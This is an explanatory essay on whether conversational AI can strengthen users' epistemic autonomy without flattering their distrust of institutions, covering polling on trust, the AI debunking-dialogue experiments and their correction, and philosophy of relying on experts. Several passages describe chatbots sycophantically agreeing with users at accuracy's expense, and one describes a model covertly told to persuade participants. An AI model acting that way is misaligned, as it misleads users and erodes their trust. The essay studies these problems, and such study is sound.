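# Can conversational AI strengthen epistemic autonomy without flattering users' distrust of institutions?

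## The question, with an example and the terms it needs

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions in ordinary language and can hold long conversations. People ask them about symptoms, elections and the news, and some of those people distrust the health agencies, governments and news organizations that usually answer such questions. A chatbot might help them reason better about what they have heard. It might also confirm their suspicion because they seem to want it confirmed. Psychologists, philosophers and the engineers who build these systems have all worked on how chatbots can help people reason without flattering their distrust.

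A user might write that health agencies and drug companies hid how dangerous the COVID-19 vaccines are, and ask for unbiased evidence rather than the official line. This message contains a medical claim about how often and how badly the vaccines harm people compared with the disease, and a separate claim about what the agencies and companies knew and whether they concealed it. Either claim could be true without the other. A company might hide data on a rare side effect of a vaccine that is still far safer than infection, or an agency might be completely open about a product that later turns out to do harm. The user also limits which sources are acceptable, since "the official line" presumably covers the agencies' own statements and perhaps any industry-funded study.

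A chatbot can fail this user by agreeing, even if every sentence in its reply is true. It might praise the user for asking hard questions and list incidents that make the agencies look bad, without explaining how relevant those incidents are to the vaccines' risks. A chatbot can also fail by dismissing the user. It might label the message misinformation, state that the vaccines are safe and effective, and recommend the website of the agency the user had ruled out. The medical content may be right, but the reply gives the user no new reason to believe it and repeats the official line they expected to hear.

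Trying to avoid either failure pushes a chatbot towards the other. A developer who penalises curt or preachy replies encourages agreement, because agreeing is the easiest way to sound warm. Penalising agreement with false claims encourages flat denials that refer the user to the authorities, since these are the easiest fix. In both cases the chatbot responds to the sort of person who seems to be asking, without examining the claims.

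### Autonomy, sycophancy and distrust

Epistemic autonomy means governing one's own beliefs by reasons one can weigh, including reasons for relying on others. The definition includes relying on others because nobody can personally check the safety of a vaccine, a bridge and a water supply. A patient who takes a cardiologist's advice because she knows roughly how cardiologists train, and has seen this one admit a mistake, is exercising epistemic autonomy. Someone is not exercising it if they accept whatever an agency announces with no idea why the agency would be likely to know, or reject whatever it announces merely because of who announced it. Philosophers disagree about the definition, and some of their accounts require more independence from other people than this one does.

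Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or avoid contradicting the user at the expense of accuracy, so a chatbot that agrees with a user who is right is not being sycophantic. An anti-institutional prior is a belief, held before the conversation, that official bodies, experts or the press are likely to mislead. It can be weak or strong and can rest on good or bad grounds.

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the result of a group's secret, harmful plan. Some conspiracy theories are true. People who suspected in 1972 that President Nixon's aides were plotting to cover up their part in the Watergate burglary were right. The claim that agencies and companies hid the dangers of the vaccines is also a conspiracy theory, whether or not it is true, but the claim that the vaccines are dangerous is not, because a product can be dangerous without anyone plotting.

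A chatbot's behavior comes largely from its training. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. People then compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. The replies raters prefer are often but not always accurate, so this training can encourage sycophancy. A company that deploys the model can steer it further with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users usually don't see. Depending on the system prompt, the same model may argue against a user's belief or play an agreeable companion, so an experiment with one set of instructions may reveal little about a product that uses another.

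### How evidence should move a belief

Much of the argument about distrust depends on how much a given piece of evidence should change someone's belief. The standard tool for this is Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. The rule is simplest when written in odds.

Suppose a drawer holds ten coins, one of which has heads on both sides. Someone takes a coin at random, so the odds that it is the trick coin are 1 to 9. She tosses it three times and gets three heads. The trick coin would give that result every time, with probability 1, while a fair coin would give it with probability 1/8. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 8. The rule is then a single multiplication:

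posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 8 = 8/9

Odds of 8 to 9 equal a probability of 8/17, or about 47%, up from 10% before the three heads. The coin is still slightly more likely to be fair.

Suppose a friend watched the same tosses but believed beforehand that half the coins in the drawer were double-headed. His odds go from 1 to 1 up to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. The two people saw the same evidence, gave it the same weight and followed the same rule, but they still disagree because they started with different odds. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change either person's odds. The ratio of 8 comes from three separate tosses, each contributing a factor of 2. Three people describing a single toss would together contribute only one factor of 2, however many times they repeated it.

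### How many people distrust, and how many ask a chatbot

Low confidence in institutions is now normal in the United States. In June 2026 the polling firm Gallup (2026) asked 1,001 adults how much confidence they had in various institutions. The share answering "a great deal" or "quite a lot" was 28% for the medical system, 17% each for newspapers and big business, 14% for television news and 9% for Congress. *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (Axios, 2026) reports that the average across the 14 institutions Gallup has tracked since 1993 was 27%, one point above the record low of 2023. The medical system's 28% is a record low for that institution. Its figure was 36% in 2019 and spiked to 51% in 2020, during the first months of the pandemic, so the fall looks steeper when measured from 2020.

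Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, has dropped more recently and faster. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 61% of adults were confident in August 2026 that the CDC provides trustworthy public health information, down from 72% in September 2024. The share who felt "very confident" fell from 29% to 13%. The public health foundation de Beaumont (2026), polling with researchers at Harvard, found that trust in the agency's recommendations fell from around 75% to 50% within a year. The health policy organisation KFF put trust in the agency on vaccine information at 47% in *Trust and Confidence in the CDC Remain at Low Point* (2026). The levels differ because the pollsters asked different questions, but all three found a decline after the agency came under new political leadership in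 early 2025.

Distrust of the CDC is no longer confined to one party. In de Beaumont's poll, trust among Democrats fell from 92% to 34% between 2025 and 2026. KFF (2026), which asked in January about vaccine information only, found that 55% of Democrats still trusted the agency, against 46% of independents and 43% of Republicans. The polls differ on how far Democrats have moved, but in both a large share of each party distrusts the agency, probably for quite different reasons. Some people think it concealed the harms of vaccines, while others think its present leaders exaggerate them.

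Official vaccine advice has been changing. By early 2026 the Trump administration had just reduced the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. In November, KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) described a new federal initiative to expand research into possible vaccine injuries, which some medical organisations had misgivings about. A chatbot that relied only on the government's position would have given parents different advice in 2024 and in 2026.

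None of this shows a general collapse of trust. In the Annenberg survey, 87% of respondents were confident in their own doctor or other primary provider, about the same as two years before. Pew Research Center found that 77% of US adults had confidence in scientists, about the same as a year earlier. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) reports that, outside the United States, median confidence in courts, elections, banks and the military is higher than it was 20 years ago. But trust in news is only 37%, according to the University of Oxford, whose Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. That is the lowest level since the institute began measuring it in 2015.

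Many people are unsure about vaccine myths, but few are convinced by them. In its June update on these myths, KFF (2026) found that 46% of US adults had come across the false claim that the COVID-19 vaccines have caused more deaths than the disease. Fewer than one in ten thought it definitely true, but the share calling it definitely false had fallen from 47% in 2023 to 39%. At least half chose "probably true" or "probably false". Adults without a health provider they trust were nearly twice as likely as other adults to lean towards believing the claim (46% against 24%). So a person who sends the message about hidden dangers may well be undecided and have no trusted health provider to ask.

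More of these people are asking chatbots. In the same May survey of 2,480 adults, KFF (2026) found 29% using AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. West Health (2026), working with Gallup in late 2025, asked different questions and found a similar share, one adult in four, using AI for health information or advice. But 51% of the 5,119 US adults whom Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in February did not use chatbots at all, mostly from lack of interest, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

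Fewer people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports weekly use of 10% across its markets, up from 7% a year earlier, with only 1% calling AI their main source. Growth in the United States is uncertain. Press Gazette (2026) concluded from the institute's data that use was not rising there or in Britain, whereas *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found a slight increase in Pew's surveys. Use for election information is lower still, at 8% of US adults, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

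How people use chatbots is more relevant to distrustful users than how many people use them. A third of those who get news from chatbots told the Reuters Institute that they ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable. That use ranks high in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. These users rely on the chatbot to judge institutions, but they have only their own judgment to assess the chatbot. In KFF's survey, 56% of adults and 69% of monthly users felt confident that they could tell true from false in health information from AI. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots told Pew they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful,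 but users could also rate a sycophantic answer as helpful.

KFF also found that 35% of adults who seek health advice from AI at least weekly leaned towards believing that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never do. The gap persisted after KFF controlled for age, race, education and party. But this is a correlation in a single survey. Chatbots may encourage such beliefs, or people who already doubt their doctors may turn to chatbots more.

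There are four main positions on how a chatbot should answer a user who distrusts institutions. Some people think it should reply with accurate, specific counterevidence, since many people who believe false conspiracy theories change their minds when they see it. Others put the user's own judgement first, and object that someone whom a machine has argued into a true belief may be no better at telling true from false. Researchers who study sycophancy worry more about chatbots that agree, because a long, friendly conversation can leave a user more confident in a mistake. And some philosophers and social scientists point out that institutions have at times deceived the public, and conclude that when users have reasons for their distrust, the chatbot should address those reasons on their merits.

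## The case for answering with evidence: AI dialogues that reduced conspiracy belief

The most influential argument for answering distrustful users with evidence comes from the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They argued against a common view in their field that facts do little to change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. On this view, the theories satisfy psychological needs, such as the need to feel certain, in control or special, or they mark someone as part of a group. A person who wants to believe for these reasons would find a way around any counterevidence.

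*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Science*, September 2024), suggested a simpler reason why earlier attempts had failed: the counterevidence was too weak and didn't address the believer's own reasons. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the sceptics who argue with them, and two people who believe the same theory may rely on quite different evidence. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, analysed what 112 Americans wrote in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that a Jewish plot is changing the ethnic makeup of the United States, and found that 60% of their claims were each made by only one person. A fact sheet that rebuts the ten most popular claims would leave most of the others unanswered.

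Earlier research could not easily test this idea because, as Dollman (2025) points out in *Debunkbot Analysis*, researchers who studied corrections had to use mostly static materials. A language model can write a different reply to each person, on almost any theory. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) argue in *Just the Facts* that even a well-informed human has only a small fraction of the counterevidence that believers' claims might call for. They suggest that conspiracy theories may survive because good counterevidence rarely reaches the people who believe them.

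If this is right, a chatbot should treat a user who is suspicious of the health agencies like anyone else who may be mistaken, by finding out their reasons and answering them. One user may be thinking of a relative who fell ill after a dose, another of a company that was slow to release its trial data, and they need different replies. Answering their reasons also respects users' ability to reason, whereas a reply designed to soothe their supposed need for certainty would treat the belief as a symptom.

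### The 2024 experiments

Costello and his co-authors ran an experiment in January 2024 and repeated it with a larger group in February and March. They recruited American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a service that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence or experiences that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, condensed the two answers into a single sentence, called the participant's focal belief. The participant rated it from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers kept only those who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or more.

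The researchers randomly assigned 60% of these believers to a debunking dialogue, in which the AI argues against the focal belief. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the participant's explanation and rating, and told it to use simple language and "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the theory. The participant and the model exchanged three rounds of messages in an average of 8.4 minutes, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. The other 40% talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone then rated the same sentence again. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups afterwards is very likely due to the conversation.

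Costello and colleagues reported that belief fell by 16.8 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the unrelated chat in January, and by 12.3 points more in the repeat. Belief in the debunking groups fell by 21% and 19% of its starting level, which most accounts of the work give as "about 20%". In January, 27% of the debunking group finished below 50, compared with 2% of the others, so nearly three quarters of the debunking group still did not lean against their theory.

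Someone whose belief falls by a fifth, from 80% to 64%, has gone from odds of 4 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1. Under the rule for updating odds, that is the right response to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.25 against the theory, which is only slightly stronger than one toss of the coin in the earlier example. The case against a faked moon landing is far stronger than that. An average can hide a few people who changed their minds completely among many who hardly moved, but most participants evidently gave the AI's arguments less weight than the arguments deserved. They may have been stubborn, or they may have sensibly discounted what an unfamiliar machine told them.

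Even so, the effect is large for this field. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pools 273 effects from 56 samples of earlier research, and Costello and colleagues give the average as 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). They report their own effects as 1.15 and 0.79. Part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. Only people who rated their theory at 50 or more could take part, so their first ratings had a small standard deviation, and dividing by a small number makes any fall look bigger. In one group in *Just the Facts*, ratings had a standard deviation of 15.6 before the dialogue and 24.6 after it. The group's fall of 10.9 points is 0.70 standard deviations using the first figure, but 0.54 using the average of the two. Costello and colleagues now use the average. Many of the earlier interventions also had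 a different aim, such as making people more resistant to theories they did not yet believe.

Belief fell for nearly every kind of theory people brought up, including theories about COVID-19 (by 11.8 points compared with the unrelated chat) and fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 points). It fell less, by 5.8 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, and the margin of error for that estimate was almost as large as the drop.

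The researchers contacted the January participants again after 10 days and after two months. On average, belief in the focal theory had not detectably risen again. About a third of the participants had dropped out by the two-month survey, but they had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed.

The January participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the ones they had not discussed fell by 3 points in the debunking group and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. For theories that a participant had believed beforehand, belief fell by 9.4 points, against 3.3 in the comparison group. Whether this spillover is good depends on why it happened. A person who learns that a favourite website was wrong about one plot has a reason to doubt its claims about others. But a person who has become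 more suspicious of conspiracy theories in general might also lower their belief in true ones, and an average over 15 false theories doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in a sample of conversations covering the main types of conspiracy theory. They rated 127 (99.2%) true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias. These results are reassuring about invented facts but less so about omissions, because true claims can still leave out evidence for the other side.

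The other check comes from the 1.2% of participants who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments on human subjects. The model was instructed to argue against these beliefs too, but belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the unrelated chat. Because fewer than 30 people had named a true conspiracy, the margin of error ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. Costello and colleagues did find a statistically significant difference between the effects on belief in true and false theories, which suggests that the model argues less convincingly when the facts are against it. With so few cases, and such famous ones, this is weak evidence about how it would handle a suspicion that is true but not yet proven.

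### The correction

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while the journal looks into them. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not screen participants as the paper described, and that an error in merging code added extra rows to the public dataset. These errors made it hard for others to reproduce some of the paper's exact values. The authors had reported the problems to the journal themselves and provided a new analysis that, they said, matched the original results in direction, statistical significance and size.

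Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying that none of the findings or conclusions would change. It also quotes Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not involved in the study but had reproduced its results with his students in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

At the end of September 2026, the authors added a corrected version to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It contains 748 screened participants from January and 1,346 from the repeat, compared with 774 and 1,553 in the paper. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 had rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still describes a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. The estimates in points above come from the original analysis and may change slightly.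 As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have announced the result of its evaluation, so the matter is probably still open.

The errors are embarrassing for such a prominent paper, but they are unlikely to overturn its main result, because the correction removes about a tenth of the participants and the difference between the groups was large. The same team has also replicated the result with new participants and a newer model. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 14.6 points among participants who argued with GPT-5.2 and by 1.4 points among those who talked to it about something else. Nyhan's experiments are a more independent check, since they involved neither the original authors nor their data.

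### New events, antisemitism and a disputed election

Most of the theories in the 2024 experiments were old, so GPT-4 Turbo could draw on years of published rebuttals. Few facts or rebuttals are available in the days after a shocking event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment within two weeks of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed 472 people with conspiratorial views about the Trump shooting and 1,042 with such views about the Kirk killing.

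Half of the participants debated their view with a version of Google's Gemini. Its instructions contained a summary of the news that separated confirmed facts, claims investigators had disproved, and open questions, such as the Trump gunman's motive. A quarter read a list of 15 facts with sources, and a quarter argued about cats and dogs. The debate lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the pet conversation after the Trump shooting and by 7.5 points more after the Kirk killing. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts, so the list alone had little effect.

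These effects are about half the size of those for older theories, which is not surprising given how little was known. When discussing the Trump shooting, the model relied less on facts and more on the point that an unanswered question is not proof of a plot. That is good advice at such a moment, and it applies equally to official accounts that go beyond the evidence. The model also wrongly told people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered, even though its instructions described the killing.

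The evidence is mixed on whether the dialogues changed how people judged later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman. Participants who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about him, compared with the other participants. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and found that the dialogue had made no detectable difference. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the dialogue group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

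Rabb and Levontin's team chose theories with a much longer history. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories, and had some of them discuss that belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, published the results. Belief fell by 13.1 points more among them than among people who had chatted about working from home, an effect similar to that for classic theories. The dialogue worked less well for the quarter of participants with the strongest antisemitic beliefs.

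Another group in this experiment chatted about working from home and then saw a warning that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. This warning is close to the dismissive reply that calls the vaccine user's message misinformation. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the warning did, so the warning alone lowered it by only about 4 points. People who saw the warning could also tell which answer the researchers wanted, so it is less likely that the dialogue's larger effect came from participants just giving that answer.

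The effect did not last as well here as in 2024, though. Average belief fell from 82 to 67 after the debunking dialogue and was 70 a month later. The comparison group's belief had also drifted down on its own by then, so Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original change was still detectable.

The effects were smallest for beliefs about elections. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run before the 2024 presidential election, with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. In one, GPT-4 Turbo answered each person's specific claims, while a similar model told a comparison group that they were wrong without giving reasons. Answering the claims lowered the belief that fraud had changed the 2020 result by 3.7 points more than contradicting people without reasons did. In the other experiment, answering the claims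 lowered that belief by 3.6 points more than a chat about pets did, and lowered participants' confidence in their own claims by 4.4 points more. But this experiment found no clear difference between answering the claims and contradicting people without reasons in how much each lowered the belief that fraud had changed the result.

Hopkins and colleagues also tried a version that fitted the arguments to each person's values. They count it as a success in their abstract, but in the supplement's pairwise comparisons its advantage over flat contradiction was not statistically significant. They also report in the abstract that the firmest deniers changed the most, but conclude in the supplement that the effect did not depend on how strongly people believed at the start.

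It is not clear why the effects were so much smaller than the 10.6 points for election theories in 2024. The participants came from Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents tend to pay less attention, but Costello and colleagues had found a fall of 11 points in another Lucid sample. The timing may have mattered more, since about 87% of these participants had voted for Trump in 2020 and he was about to run again.

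### How far this applies to someone who asks for evidence

All of these participants were paid, and the researchers removed those who failed attention checks or, in most of the experiments, wrote carelessly. In *Just the Facts*, 56% of participants had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over, and 45% were Christian, compared with 62%. They had signed up without knowing that the subject would be conspiracy theories, so the samples aren't limited to people who enjoy debating them. But someone who distrusts universities enough to refuse their surveys wouldn't appear in the data. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. Even among paid participants, 32 people quit the debate about the Trump shooting before the end, while 3 quit the chat about pets and none of those given the list to read quit.

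Unlike these participants, the user who asks for unbiased evidence about the vaccines started the conversation. That user could be easier to persuade, since a person who asks for evidence has at least some interest in it. The user could also be harder to persuade, because the request rules out official sources, a condition that no participant in these experiments set. The experiments can't show which tendency is stronger.

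The AI in the experiments had each participant's survey answers about what they believed, how strongly and why. A chatbot that receives a one-line message has almost none of this information, which suggests it would have to ask what led the user to suspect concealment before it could reply in the way that worked.

The AI's instructions are a bigger difference. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers told participants they would talk to a neutral AI, but had instructed it to change their minds. A company that did this to users who had asked for unbiased evidence would be deceiving them, and some philosophers would object to the persuasion even if the company disclosed it. In later experiments, the same team told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, and detected no reduction in the effect.

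Even so, the researchers in all these studies wrote the chatbot's instructions on the assumption that the belief was false. That was nearly always correct, because they were studying false conspiracy theories. But in ordinary use, a chatbot has to work out whether the user is right before deciding what to argue. The vaccine message also combines a claim about medical risk with one about concealment, and the experiments would have put both in one sentence with one rating. A 12-point fall in that rating could mean that the user now thinks the vaccines are safer, the agencies are more honest, or a little of each.

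The idea that believers have rarely met good counterevidence also needs more support. If it is true, belief should fall less among people who have already heard many arguments against their theory, since the AI has less new information to give them. In *Just the Facts*, their belief fell about as much as everyone else's. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of counterevidence matters more than the amount, which is possible, since a person can hear many bad arguments against a theory. But belief fell less among people who said the arguments they had heard were weak, even though on this account they should have had the most to learn. Perhaps they were harder to convince in general. The researchers ran both tests after seeing the data, so neither settles the question.

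Distrust of the AI reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. When Costello and colleagues pooled their 2026 and 2024 data, covering 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a further fall in belief of about 2 points. Belief still fell by nearly 11 points among people with low trust in AI. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* is the study closest in subject to the vaccine example, and according to its full title, chatbots reduce such beliefs despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that a chatbot corrects misconceptions less effectively when people see it as partisan. A user who thinks that chatbots repeat the official line might react the same way.

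Distrust of institutions has had much less attention, although it defines the users in question. In their larger 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues asked five questions about institutional trust and found that belief fell further among people with more of it. In a separate analysis of that experiment, institutional trust was the strongest predictor of the size of the effect. This suggests that the dialogues work least well for distrustful users, although belief fell in every subgroup the researchers examined. However, they asked the questions after the conversation, so the persuasion could have raised trust, for example by talking a participant out of a theory about a government plot. Rabb and colleagues also asked about institutions only at the end, and for this reason decided not to test whether trust had made a difference. None of these studies measured trust in institutions beforehand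 and then compared how far belief fell among trusting and distrustful people.

The dialogues hardly changed trust. The debate about the Trump shooting did not detectably raise trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there was barely an official explanation to trust. The debate about Kirk raised it by 5 points compared with the chat about pets, but not significantly more than the list of facts did. Hopkins and colleagues asked participants whether votes would be counted fairly in 2024 and found no significant change in either experiment, even though belief in 2020 election fraud had fallen.

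A separate team has had somewhat more success by rebutting false election rumours before voters read them. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) studied 5,432 registered voters in the days before the 2024 election. Those who received AI-written rebuttals shortly before reading the rumours believed them less and trusted elections more. A week or two after the vote, they still believed the rumours less, but the gain in trust had mostly gone. The researchers think the election result may have outweighed the rebuttals' effect on trust, since voters whose side wins usually become more confident in the count. A plain article reduced belief in the rumours about as well as a chatbot.

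A debunking dialogue can therefore lower belief in a particular conspiracy while leaving general distrust largely unchanged. Whether that is a failure depends on the aim. Someone who stops believing that agencies hid thousands of vaccine deaths, but still wants to see the agencies' data before accepting their next announcement, has responded to the evidence about the deaths. That evidence is a weak guide to how honest the agencies will be next time, so there is no reason it should have made this person much more trusting.

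## The case for protecting the user's own judgement: what epistemic autonomy requires

A conversation with an AI can correct someone's belief in one conspiracy theory without making them better at judging the next one. Costello and colleagues mainly measured what people believed after such conversations. Philosophers who value epistemic autonomy also care how people reached a new belief and whether they could defend it without the AI's help. They would rather a chatbot helped users decide for themselves what to believe than steered them towards a belief, even a true one.

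How much a chatbot must do to protect a user's judgement depends on what epistemic autonomy is. Matheson and Lougheed (2021) survey the answers in the introduction to their collection *Epistemic Autonomy*. Some philosophers understand it as independence from what other people say, and others as directing one's own thinking well, which includes choosing whom to rely on. Still others argue that people can think for themselves only if those around them treat them in certain ways.

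### Why nobody can be fully independent

Descartes, Locke and Kant all urged the Enlightenment ideal of independence, which is to use your own understanding instead of borrowing other people's. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker describes someone who meets this ideal as accepting only what she has found out for herself. Such a person would not take the word of health agencies, their critics or a chatbot about vaccines. Fricker thinks that any human being who lived this way would be paranoid, cognitively impaired or deeply incoherent.

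In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) wrote that he believed smoking causes lung cancer, although he had no evidence for it himself. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. He also doubted that he could ever understand some of the evidence, such as the case for relativity, because he had struggled with first-year calculus.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then measured 300,000 interesting events to find the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. If knowing something requires having all the evidence oneself, none of the 99 knew their own result.

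Hardwig concluded that people can rationally believe a claim without having evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to think that someone else has the evidence. He also argued that laypeople should normally defer to experts, and should not read up on a medical problem and then diagnose it themselves. But he made an exception when laypeople have grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure.

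The user who thinks agencies hid the dangers of the vaccines is claiming this exception. Hardwig's argument therefore supports deferring to the agencies on the medical question only if the accusation is unfounded, and he gives laypeople little help in judging whether it is.

He also held that an expert's word is not itself evidence for what the expert says. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this part of the argument and keeps the rest. Likelihood ratios help show why. Suppose a regulator would declare a safe vaccine safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 5% of the time. Its declaration then has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of safety, which is strong evidence. But a user who thinks the regulator would call any vaccine safe gives the declaration a ratio of 1, and on that assumption is right to ignore it. Repeating the declaration doesn't give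 this user what they need, which is a reason to think the regulator would have reported a danger.

Independent thinking still has some value, especially among experts. Dellsén defends it as an ideal for experts in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, and argues in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* that other people benefit when someone works a question out alone. Agreement is stronger evidence when each person has examined the question than when everyone has copied one source. If millions of people take their view of a vaccine from the same chatbot, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the chatbot's answer.

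### Choosing whom to rely on

On the second account, a person can rely on others and remain autonomous if she does it well. Matheson and Lougheed quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who says that an autonomous person may accept someone else's judgement but must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct. Nathan King describes this as thinking "for ourselves, not by ourselves". The definition of epistemic autonomy given earlier follows this account.

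Zagzebski (2012), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that anyone who trusts herself is committed to trusting some other people too. Everyone has to trust their own senses and reasoning, since any attempt to check them would rely on them. Other people have the same basic abilities, so it would be inconsistent to trust only one's own, and some of those people are better placed to answer a particular question. Her account of when to defer to them draws on Joseph Raz, who held roughly that an authority is legitimate when people would act on their own reasons better by following it than by deciding for themselves. Zagzebski extends this to belief, so a patient should accept her cardiologist's view if she has conscientiously judged that doing so is more likely to get her to the truth than working it out alone.

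Baril points out in a review of the book that Zagzebski argues entirely from the point of view of the person deciding what to believe. This makes her conclusion attractive to people who dislike authority, because nobody imposes it on them. It also means a person can reason conscientiously and still choose the wrong authority.

Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, describes how this could happen. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from some relevant sources, perhaps by accident, because their friends share their interests and politics. Hearing those sources can fix the problem. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust everyone outside, so they may often hear the other side and dismiss it each time.

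Some groups also tell their members in advance what outsiders will say. If a leader predicts that the press will deny a plot, members expect a denial whether or not the plot is real, so the denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The correct prediction also makes the leader look well informed. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, the theory that a Washington pizza restaurant was the centre of a child-trafficking ring. An armed believer searched the restaurant, found no children and surrendered to the police. Others on his online forum decided he must have been a paid actor.

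Nguyen also argues that neutral evidence can't be counted on to settle such disputes, because nearly all evidence reaches us through other people. Someone who accepts the evidence for climate change is trusting journalists, who trust scientists, who trust each other's instruments and software. Showing a graph to someone who distrusts all of them won't achieve much. A group that distrusts most outsiders isn't necessarily wrong, though, since opponents of the Nazis in 1930s Germany had good reason to do so.

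His account is probably too pessimistic about most people who hold conspiracy beliefs. He suggests that showing outside evidence to members of an echo chamber is useless or worse, but in the debunking dialogues, belief fell for nearly every kind of theory. Perhaps few of the paid participants belonged to a closed community of believers, though, and such communities might not have learned to distrust AI as they distrust the press.

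### How other people affect one's autonomy

The third account is relational and makes autonomy depend partly on a person's standing with others. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, summarises Benjamin Elzinga's version, on which an autonomous person must see herself as a full member of the community that produces and shares knowledge. Matheson and Lougheed describe a chapter by Alessandra Tanesini, who holds that autonomy has value only when others treat a person as answerable for her beliefs, which means regarding her as able to explain and defend them. Tanesini adds that people can lose trust in their own judgement when others persistently deny them this standing.

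*How should we respond to people "doing their own research?"*, from the public health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, says that some people research on their own after a doctor dismissed them for asking a question. A chatbot that brushes aside the vaccine message repeats that experience, a problem that this account explains and the other two miss.

But an agreeable chatbot could make users feel like respected contributors to a debate while their beliefs become less accurate. The relational account is most useful as an addition to the second account. It adds that users should be able to object to what a chatbot tells them, and that the reply should address the objection.

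### "Do your own research"

People who distrust experts often tell each other to do their own research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) interpret the slogan as a method of looking into questions that experts have already answered and reaching your own conclusions. In *What does it mean to "do your own research?"*, Chinn, Hasell and Shao (2024) analysed Facebook and Instagram posts about food, vaccines and reproductive health. They found that people used the slogan to promote everything from treatments that experts recommend to conspiracy theories.

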